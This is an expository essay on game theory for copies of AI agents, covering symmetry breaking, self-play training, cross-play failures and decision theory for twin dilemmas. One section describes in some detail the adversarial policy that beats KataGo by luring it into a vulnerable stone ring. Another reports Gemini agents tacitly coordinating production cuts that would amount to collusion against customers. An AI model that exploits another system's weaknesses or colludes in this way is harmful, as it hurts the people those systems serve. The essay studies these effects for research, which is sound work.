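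Copies that couldn't tell themselves apart should not score that high. If each independently chooses the first of two actions with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but also that they queried the copies as Players 1 and 2. Those numbers are the most likely explanation for Luna's success.

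Predicting what the other copy will do is a poor substitute for being assigned a role. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that when several targets look equally good, an agent that predicts a copy of itself learns only that the copy is as uncertain as it is. In a cooperative task, agents that made such predictions did worse than agents that acted on what they saw. The predicting agents did comparatively well in a competitive version, but the most reliable method in these tests was to assign the work according to differences in the scene.

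### Signals and coin tosses

An outside signal can also keep players from colliding. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives a version of Chicken in which both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields two-thirds of the time and averages 4⅔.

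Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only what to do. A player told to "hold firm" knows the other will yield, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A player told to "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each averages 5.

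This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended move, possibly linked to the others' recommendations, and no player gains by deviating alone. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations. No signal can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the signal.

A public coin toss isn't enough to coordinate copies. If both see heads and neither knows which of them it favors, they will respond alike and can still collide. Aumann's mediator avoids this by sending each player a separate message.

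Copies can create a difference between them if each draws a random number, shows it to the other, and lets the higher number go first. Two random ten-digit binary numbers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being equal. Patil and colleagues built a similar ranking into a neural network whose policy all the agents share. In a game that rewards two players only for choosing different actions, agents with the ranking always succeeded, while agents without it succeeded about half the time, as expected from random choice. In simulated combat, a version with unstructured noise in place of the ranking won no battles, which suggests that randomness helps only if the agents can use it to agree on who does what. These agents were all on the same side, however. Rivals would each want to announce the higher number, so they would need a trusted third party or some cryptographic check on the draw.

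Agents that can't talk but meet repeatedly can use their history to coordinate. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) analyzes players who randomize until they happen to act differently, then follow a convention that turns the accident into a lasting pattern. For example, after one of two agents happens to cross a narrow bridge first, they might let that agent go first every time, or they might take turns from then on. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) also studies players who use precedents to coordinate.

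The players need the same convention, and choosing one can itself be a coordination problem. If one agent expects to keep its place and the other expects to take turns, they will collide again. Bhaskar found that a slight conflict of interest often leaves a single best convention. Copies may not need such a conflict to settle on one, because they already share any convention that is part of their policy.

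### Which strategies survive newcomers

In a large population, it also matters whether a new strategy can spread when only a few agents use it. Biologists call a strategy *S* evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *M*, either *M* does worse than *S* against *S*, or the two do equally well against *S* but *M* does worse than *S* against *M*.

The comparison against *M* makes the mixed strategy in Hawk-Dove stable. Every strategy earns 0.8 against an opponent who fights 20% of the time, so a player would lose nothing by switching. But suppose a few newcomers always fight. Against a newcomer, the original players average −0.8 and other newcomers average −4. If the newcomers always share instead, the original players average 1.2 against them and other newcomers get 1. In general, the original players do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. The gap is *C*/2 times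 the square of the difference between the two probabilities of fighting, which is positive whenever those probabilities differ. Once players can see roles, however, the 20% strategy is no longer stable, because a few players who follow an ownership rule do better against each other than the original players do against them.

Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a population can reach the 20% balance in two ways. Each individual may fight at random 20% of the time, or 20% of individuals may always fight while the rest never do. Strangers who meet at random would fight equally often in either case, but an agent that always fights will fight its own copy every time, even if aggressive agents make up only 20% of the market.

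The Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more than three-quarters of a population hunt stag, stag hunting spreads, and if slightly fewer do, hare hunting takes over. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both stable, as is everyone defecting in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy. Learning agents may also change their strategies differently from evolving populations, so training may not find a strategy even if it is evolutionarily stable.

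### One policy for a whole team

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, studied common-payoff games, in which every player receives the same payoff. They proved that if no small change to the players' shared policy improves the result, the policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can help the team by changing its own policy alone, however large the change. This guarantee does not carry over to copies that compete with each other.

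The proof supposes that one agent could help the team by switching to some other action. If every agent switches to that action with a tiny probability ε, the chance that exactly one switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is roughly proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The team would therefore gain on average from a small change to the shared policy, which contradicts the starting assumption that no such change helps.

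Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both choose the same group. If the taxis can't tell themselves apart, their best policy is to toss separate fair coins, which earns 1.5 on average. This is an equilibrium because neither taxi can change the average while the other tosses a coin.

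But choosing "home" and "work" equally often is unstable if both taxis can change. If one starts to choose "home" 51% of the time, the other does best by always choosing "work", and the pair can then reach the outcome where one chooses "home" and the other "work", which earns 2. But if both taxis have drifted to 51% and both respond by always choosing "work", they earn 1.

Emmons and colleagues proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, the best shared policy is stable against joint changes only if it involves no randomness. In random games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was always stable in games where players got the highest payoffs by choosing the same action.

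Agents can also do better by following a predictable policy than by trying for a larger reward. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if they all choose *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If each robot tries for the larger reward by independently choosing *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, they get the right split only about 39% of the time, so always choosing *a* is better. It is also stable.

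The guarantee doesn't cover copies that compete. In Hawk-Dove, the best policy for both copies to follow is to share every time, but if only one copy deviates, its payoff rises from 1 to 2. When several teams compete, the guarantee applies only within each team, whose members all receive the same payoff.

### When there are several equilibria

Aumann asks why a player should expect the others to play their parts in an equilibrium, especially when the game has several equilibria. Equilibrium makes sense, Aumann argues, if each player somehow knows which strategies the others are using. Copies may come closer to this than most players, because a copy that knows its own policy, and knows that it faces a copy in the same position, also knows the other's policy. But this doesn't settle what the policy should be, such as whether to hunt stag or hare.

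One example in Nash's 1951 paper has two equilibria without randomness, each better for a different player, and a mixed one. Nash doesn't derive which will occur, but remarks that people in tests tended toward one of the two non-random equilibria. In that equilibrium, a player whose partner deviated would lose 1, compared with 4 in the other.

Sometimes one equilibrium stands out as a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses symmetry to identify focal points. Suppose two agents have to choose the same box from four gray ones and a red one. The gray boxes are interchangeable, so the red box is the only choice that doesn't require picking arbitrarily among equivalents. If several choices are unique in this way, the players also need to agree on which is most prominent. In the Stag Hunt, for example, hunting stag stands out for its payoff and hunting hare for its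 safety.

Agents may also fail to find a symmetric equilibrium. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is, in general, as hard as the fixed-point problem behind Nash's proof. Computer scientists don't expect that problem to have a fast general solution. There are fast methods for two-player zero-sum games and for games with very many known symmetries.

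Where several strategies are stable, the one a population reaches may depend on its history. Maynard Smith and Parker describe a version of Hawk-Dove in which animals can react to each other during a contest. In one stable outcome, everyone shares but fights back if attacked. In the other, the population is a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack but run away if the opponent fights back. Both outcomes are stable under the same payoffs, and which one a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

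## What training by self-play converges to

Equilibrium theory identifies the strategies agents could settle on, but agents still have to learn them. In self-play, an agent learns against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Their program picks a game, and one model plays both sides, with a prompt that states which side it is on. On each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, the winner scores 1 and the loser −1, or both score 0 for a draw. The program compares each side's score with a running average for that game and side, because one side may have a built-in advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. It then adjusts the model's weights so that what a side wrote becomes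 a little more probable if that side scored above its average, and a little less probable if it scored below. The updated model plays both sides of the next batch of games.

Self-play requires no examples of good play, and the opponent is never far too strong or too weak. But the opponent keeps changing, so a strategy that beats the current model may be useless against a later one.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a copy

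In 1951, the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, a simple model of this kind of learning. Each player counts how often its opponent has made each move, assumes that the opponent picks moves at random with those frequencies, and plays the best reply.

Suppose two copies learn rock-paper-scissors by this rule, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Both start with rock, and when two moves look equally good, they switch to the one they haven't just played.

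| Round | Both copies play | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply to that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors (tied with paper) |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Rock (tied with scissors) |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | Rock |
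| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | Paper (tied with rock) |

Both copies have the same record to go on, so they always make the same move and every round is a draw. They cycle through the moves forever, spending three rounds on each, but the score alone doesn't show this. An outsider who knew the rule could beat either copy every time.

But the average of all their moves settles. After 900 rounds each copy has played rock 301 times, paper 299 times and scissors 300 times, which is almost exactly the equilibrium of one-third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play the averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

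*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as how much more the best possible opponent would earn against it than that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. The amount earned under perfect play is called the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0. A copy's current move always has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, while the average strategy after *n* rounds has an exploitability of 1/*n* in this example, or 0.11 after nine rounds and 0.001 after 900.

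### Why the averages work

A second family of methods tracks regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the single best move in every round. In the table, each copy has earned 0 after nine rounds. It would have earned 1 by always playing paper, so its total regret is 1, or 0.11 per round.

One such method, regret matching, calculates a regret for each move and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their regrets, treating negative regrets as zero. Here it would produce the same first three rounds, after which each copy would independently choose paper or scissors with equal probability. An opponent who knows that a player uses fictitious play can keep exploiting it, but regret matching drives average regret toward zero against any opponent.

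If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose player A has earned an average of *u* per round, so player B has earned −*u*, and neither has an average regret above ε. Then no move would have earned A more than *u* + ε against B's average strategy. No move would have earned B more than −*u* + ε against A's average strategy either, so that strategy guarantees A at least *u* − ε. The value of the game to A therefore lies between *u* − ε and *u* + ε, and each average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε.

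The last step works only because B's gain is A's loss. The guarantee also covers only the averages, but developers normally release the latest version of a model, which may be anywhere on the circle. Programs that beat professional poker players used a form of regret minimization designed for games with many steps, but Wang and colleagues note that this method is hard to apply directly to games with very many positions.

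### AlphaZero and AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone by playing itself, and it beat the strongest existing program in each. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move estimates better match the search's choices and its forecasts better match the results.

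AlphaZero used its latest network and didn't average over earlier ones, so the guarantee above doesn't explain its success. One possible explanation is that strong Go and chess players rarely form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. According to one theory that Wang and colleagues discuss, such games become more transitive as players improve, meaning that these cycles become rarer. An agent that keeps beating its previous version would then really be getting better.

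StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map, has more obvious circles of strategies. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defense can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender. DeepMind found that an agent in plain self-play could cycle through such strategies indefinitely, losing the ability to beat ones it had beaten before.

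DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents for AlphaStar (2019). The main agents played against themselves and frozen copies of past agents, and they more often faced the ones they found hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. This training method resembles fictitious play, because each main agent has to do well against a mixture of past opponents. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

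### The hole in KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains much as AlphaZero did and is far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one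 move before the capture.

The attacker is otherwise bad at Go. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the cycle exists even at a superhuman level. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it found a slightly different version of the trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two defenses of their own by training a new attacker against each.

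| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in some self-play games (May 2023 network) | 47% | 4,096 |
| More of these, some taken from newer attacks (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the program with the new type of network was weaker than KataGo. The defenses made attacks harder. One newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defense when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But none of the defenses was secure against new attackers, even though a person can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

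The program in the last row had learned only from games against itself, so its weakness can't come from the type of network that KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably the cause, because an agent has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They haven't proved this, and they acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. But the explanation is plausible, because if neither copy knows that rings are vulnerable, neither will attack them, and training will never correct the mistake.

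Self-play made KataGo strong against nearly everyone, including people it had never trained against, but KataGo lost to opponents that had trained specifically to beat it. An agent can therefore beat a wide range of rivals and still lose almost every game to one of them. When agents share a model, anyone who can run a copy can practice against it in private, and any winning strategy they find will work against every other copy. The strategy may also work against different designs, though less well. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without having trained against either.

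### Games that are not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, learning can settle into a stable pattern that is bad for everyone. Two agents that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no regret, because neither would have earned more by always cooperating against a constant defector. Two agents that always hunt hare in the Stag Hunt have no regret either.

Copies can also reach an equilibrium on average and still do badly. Suppose two copies use fictitious play in Chicken with the earlier payoffs (*V* = 2 and *C* = 10), and both start with Dove. The best reply to Dove is Hawk, so in round two they fight and get −4 each. They go back to Dove until Hawk makes up only a fifth of their past moves, and from then on they fight every fifth round. Their average strategy approaches 20% Hawk, which is the mixed equilibrium. But they always play Hawk at the same time, like the copies with a shared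 seed, so they average 0 per round instead of the equilibrium payoff of 0.8. If one had started with Hawk and the other with Dove, they would have kept those roles and never fought.

In other games, even the averages never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a version of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum, with each run of the same move longer than the last.

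In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied learning agents in games where defecting is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire often when apples were scarce, and agents with larger networks fired more. In a second game, two wolves hunted prey and earned more if both were close by at the capture. Larger networks led to more cooperation in that game, so greater capability did not consistently lead to either conflict or cooperation. Each agent learned with its own network, so the agents in a pair shared a design but were not copies.

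### Same recipe, different agent

Self-play can also produce agents that cooperate perfectly with their copies but not with other agents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine, because its copy will always choose the same one. But agents from different training runs settle on different levers, so a pair of them scores only about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

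Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains agents to do this. It still pairs an agent with a copy of itself, but at the start of each game it randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable, separately for each side. Two copies that have both learned to pull the third lever will now usually pull different levers. Only choices that the relabeling doesn't affect, such as the 0.9 lever, still work reliably.

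Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can exchange only a few hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own copies but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent used a certain color hint to signal discarding the first card, but its partner took the hint to signal playing the second. Training with Other-Play, which shuffles the colors, left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93 and raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a second training task, in which agents predict whether a card is playable, raised the cross-play score further, to 22.07.

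These figures overstate the effect of the random start, because the 12 agents in each group also had four different network designs. Hu and colleagues mention another self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, but they had selected it because it did well in cross-play.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. The agents in each group had the same code, settings and network design and differed only in their random starts. The researchers also varied an "entropy bonus", which rewards an agent during training for keeping its choices random, so that it doesn't commit too early to an arbitrary habit. After training, each agent took the action to which it assigned the highest probability.

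| Players in Hanabi | Weak bonus: self-play | Weak bonus: cross-play | Strong bonus: self-play | Strong bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the weak bonus, four-player teams of identical copies were nearly perfect, but teams whose members came from different runs scored almost nothing. With the strong bonus, this gap nearly disappeared in games with two to four players.

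Forkel and colleagues proved that in an idealized version of this training, a large enough bonus makes training reach the same policy from every random start, one that treats interchangeable options alike. But that policy may be useless. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, they could close the gap only with a bonus so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

More compatible agents can also score lower when they play with themselves. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares Other-Play with a method whose first stage uses no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 in cross-play, whereas the agents without conventions scored 20.52 and 20.41.

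Differences in code may matter less than differences in the random start. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the program, to imitate what separate teams might produce when implementing the same method. They discarded the 11 variants whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from different random starts of one variant averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. The result covers one game and one method.

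Hanabi is cooperative, but rivals need conventions too. In Chicken, one training run might settle on the rule that the first to arrive keeps the prize, and another on the opposite rule. Copies from the same run would share a rule, but when agents from different runs met, both would fight if the one that favors first-comers arrived first. A truce between copies could break down in the same way if one side retrained its model from scratch. This danger is probably smaller for language models than for Hanabi agents, because language models learn from human writing, which already contains many conventions.

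### Language models trained against themselves

In *SPIRAL*, the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier was 52.3% near the start of training and 50.9% near the end. These win rates are a poor measure of progress because any model will roughly break even with a near-copy. Results against other models are more informative. Across six games, three of which were not used in training, the win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% after it.

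Liu and colleagues also trained a model against one fixed opponent, the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved less on other tasks than the self-play model. The researchers think it had learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Self-play also raised one small model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training had included no such problems.

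The gains in play look smaller next to a better baseline. A model trained to follow instructions, but not by self-play, averaged 57.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost as much as the self-play model. In the negotiation game it won 46.2%, compared with 33.2% for the self-play model, even though the self-play model had practiced that game.

When one model learned both sides of a contest without separate running averages for each side, it gradually stopped reasoning before it moved. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

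*MARSHAL* (2025) extends self-play for language models to cooperative games as well as competitive ones. It assigns credit to individual turns, so one bad move in a long game doesn't count against the good ones, and it adjusts scores separately for each agent. It reports that the skills learned in games carry over to systems in which several agents solve reasoning problems together.

The win rates don't establish that SPIRAL's agents reach an equilibrium, though a survey by Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, likens what they learn to reaching one. KataGo also broke even with itself and beat nearly everyone else, yet a simple trick could defeat it. A test for equilibrium would need to measure exploitability, for instance by training a new opponent against the finished model and seeing how much that opponent could win.

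### Cooperation without training

Language-model agents can also adjust to each other within a single series of games, without any change to their weights. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play repeated games in separate sessions, so no agent could read another's reasoning. They conclude that such agents tend to cooperate rather than move to a Nash equilibrium.

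One of the games is a simple model of firms choosing how much to produce. In the two-player version, each player's payoff is its own quantity multiplied by 15 minus the total quantity. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, they earn about 28 each, but if one of them then raises its quantity to 5.625, it earns about 32 and the other earns about 21. The game is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma with a continuous range of choices instead of two.

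Both agents began at a quantity of 5. In round two the first agent dropped to 4 while the second stayed at 5, but by round five both had reached 3.75. When the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, the agent retaliated by raising its own quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent backed down. Cooperation faded near the end, with one agent moving up to 4.5 in the second-to-last round and playing its best reply in the last. Between real firms, such cooperation would be collusion at their customers' expense.

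How far the agents cooperated depended heavily on their instructions. When told to maximize their profit in the current round only, they reached the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximize their total over many rounds, they changed their choices very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Yao and colleagues print the cooperative prompt for a game in which agents bid for shares of a resource, and it supplies much of the strategy. It says that everyone gains if all the players lower their bids together, and it suggests bidding low as a signal, matching an opponent who does the same and punishing one who doesn't. The experiment shows that the agents can carry out such a plan without talking to each other, but not that they would come up with it.

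Cooperation also required the agents to see what each of the others had done. In games with more than two players, they behaved erratically when they could see only the total, even though that was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs.

The agents did not know each other's payoffs, and their written reasoning indicates that they assumed the other player's payoffs matched their own. When the researchers made the payoffs slightly unequal, the agents still acted as if they were equal. Once the difference was large enough, the agents abruptly stopped cooperating and played their best replies.

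## Whether a copy should expect its choice to be mirrored

The Gemini agents that cut back their output together could each see and respond to the other's earlier choices. In a single round with no communication, a player has nothing to respond to, and it should defect according to the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But copies will probably make the same choice, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether having that information gives a player a reason to cooperate.

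*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and its psychological twin choosing in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but neither choice affects the other. Defecting earns an agent $1,000 more whatever its twin does, yet if both defect, each gets a thousandth of what it would have got had both cooperated.

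### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes putting a similar problem to 20 friends. Each had to make a single choice, without consulting anyone, to cooperate with or defect against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

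Hofstadter argues that if reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so the answer must be to cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

Hofstadter used an example from arithmetic to answer people who thought this sounded like voodoo. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 will now expect the other child to have 39 too, without thinking that the correction changed the other child's answer.

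Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One cooperator tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected. Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, assumed that the others thought much as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate, which was nearly right. He then defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. An agent can use its own inclinations to predict what its copies will do without treating its final choice as evidence about theirs.

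Hofstadter's argument is weakest where it moves from "we will all reach the same answer" to "the answer is to cooperate". Someone who thinks dominance is decisive can agree that the twin will reach the same answer and conclude that both will defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned this way in one of Kundu and colleagues' tests, after reading that the other player was 100% similar to it. The argument works only if a player can treat the answer as still open and choose between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting.

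Similarity can also make players doubt each other. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of 20 people can push a button for a certain $100. Anyone who refrains gets $1,000 if nobody pushes, and nothing otherwise. A player who notices that they are hesitating slightly has reason to think the others are too. Once each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, pushing pays better on average, and a player who sees this will expect the others to see it as well.

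### The causal reply

Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, choose the action with the best expected effects. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) compares the twin's dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take an opaque box and may also take $1,000 from a transparent one. Before the person chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it has predicted the person will leave the $1,000, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

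A player facing a twin is in the same position. Defecting is like taking the extra $1,000, and the million depends on what the twin does, which the player can't affect. Lewis concluded that a player should defect no matter how alike the two are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

The obvious objection is that people who reason like Lewis end up poorer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that they never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it was already settled whether the million was there for them. On this view, cooperators are richer because they had more generous twins, and each cooperator still gave up $1,000 for nothing.

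This reply is consistent, but it applies only to an agent that cannot affect its twin's choice. A developer who writes one policy for both copies causes both choices, so even a causal decision theorist would program them to cooperate with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Newcomb's problem: a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding promise to leave the $1,000 if it took effect before the prediction. When rival owners each instruct one copy, neither owner causes both choices, so they face the original dilemma.

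### The evidential answer

An evidential decision theorist chooses the action that would be the best news. Suppose the payoffs are the 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, and a copy makes the same choice as its opponent with probability *q*. Given that it cooperates, its average payoff is 2*q*. Given that it defects, its average payoff is *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is therefore better news if *q* is above 3/4. Lewis calculated that with thousands and millions of dollars at stake, *q* only needs to be above 0.5005, so the causal and evidential theories disagree even about a very poor replica.

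The standard objection to evidential decision theory comes from Skyrms, who imagined a world in which smoking is harmless. Some people there have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. An evidential decision theorist seems committed to giving up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though giving it up can't remove the lesion.

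One defence of evidential decision theory is that people can already feel how much they want to smoke, so they learn nothing new by smoking. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an evidential theorist who uses this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By Lewis's comparison, the theorist would also defect against a twin.

Language models that sample their answers separately face a version of this difficulty. The better a copy knows its own tendencies, the less evidential reason it has to cooperate. In the earlier example, an observer thinks it equally likely that a model cooperates 90% or 10% of the time. Suppose the observer is itself a copy of that model. If it cooperates, it should expect the other copy to cooperate with probability 82%, and if it defects, 18%. Cooperating then averages 1.64 and defecting 1.36. But if the copy has read its own test results and knows that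 the true figure is 90%, it should expect the other copy to cooperate 90% of the time whatever it does itself. Defecting then averages 2.8 and cooperating 1.8.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The twin runs the same procedure, so an agent that imagines the procedure producing "cooperate" has to imagine both twins cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which must give the same answer to the same sum. A lesion doesn't run the agent's decision procedure, so a functional decision theorist can smoke in the smoking lesion problem and still cooperate with a twin.

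This approach also gives a solution to the copy that knows its own odds of cooperating. If the copy is choosing the policy that both copies share, it can ask what odds it would like both to have, and the best answer is 100%. However, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that functional decision theorists defect against an agent that doesn't share their decision function, such as a causal decision theorist.

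Thinking in terms of policies isn't enough by itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that one twin's policy doesn't physically cause the other's, just as one twin's action doesn't cause the other's. Functional decision theorists treat the link between the twins as logical, but they would need something like a formal theory of logical causation to make this precise.

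In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks this gap is serious. If an agent's decision function outputs "cooperate", then to evaluate defection the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what else the agent should imagine being different. Functional decision theorists often reply that causal decision theory requires impossible suppositions too. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that it doesn't, because a causal theorist who imagines acting differently can also imagine that the world started out slightly differently.

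*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. Its example is a pair of calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign whenever the other doesn't. If the people using one of them read its minus sign as "positive", the two calculators do the same sums, and otherwise they do different ones. This problem seems to matter little in practice for two copies with the same weights and the same prompt. It matters more if someone has retrained one copy or given it another goal, because functional decision theory has no agreed way to decide how much of the procedure they still share.

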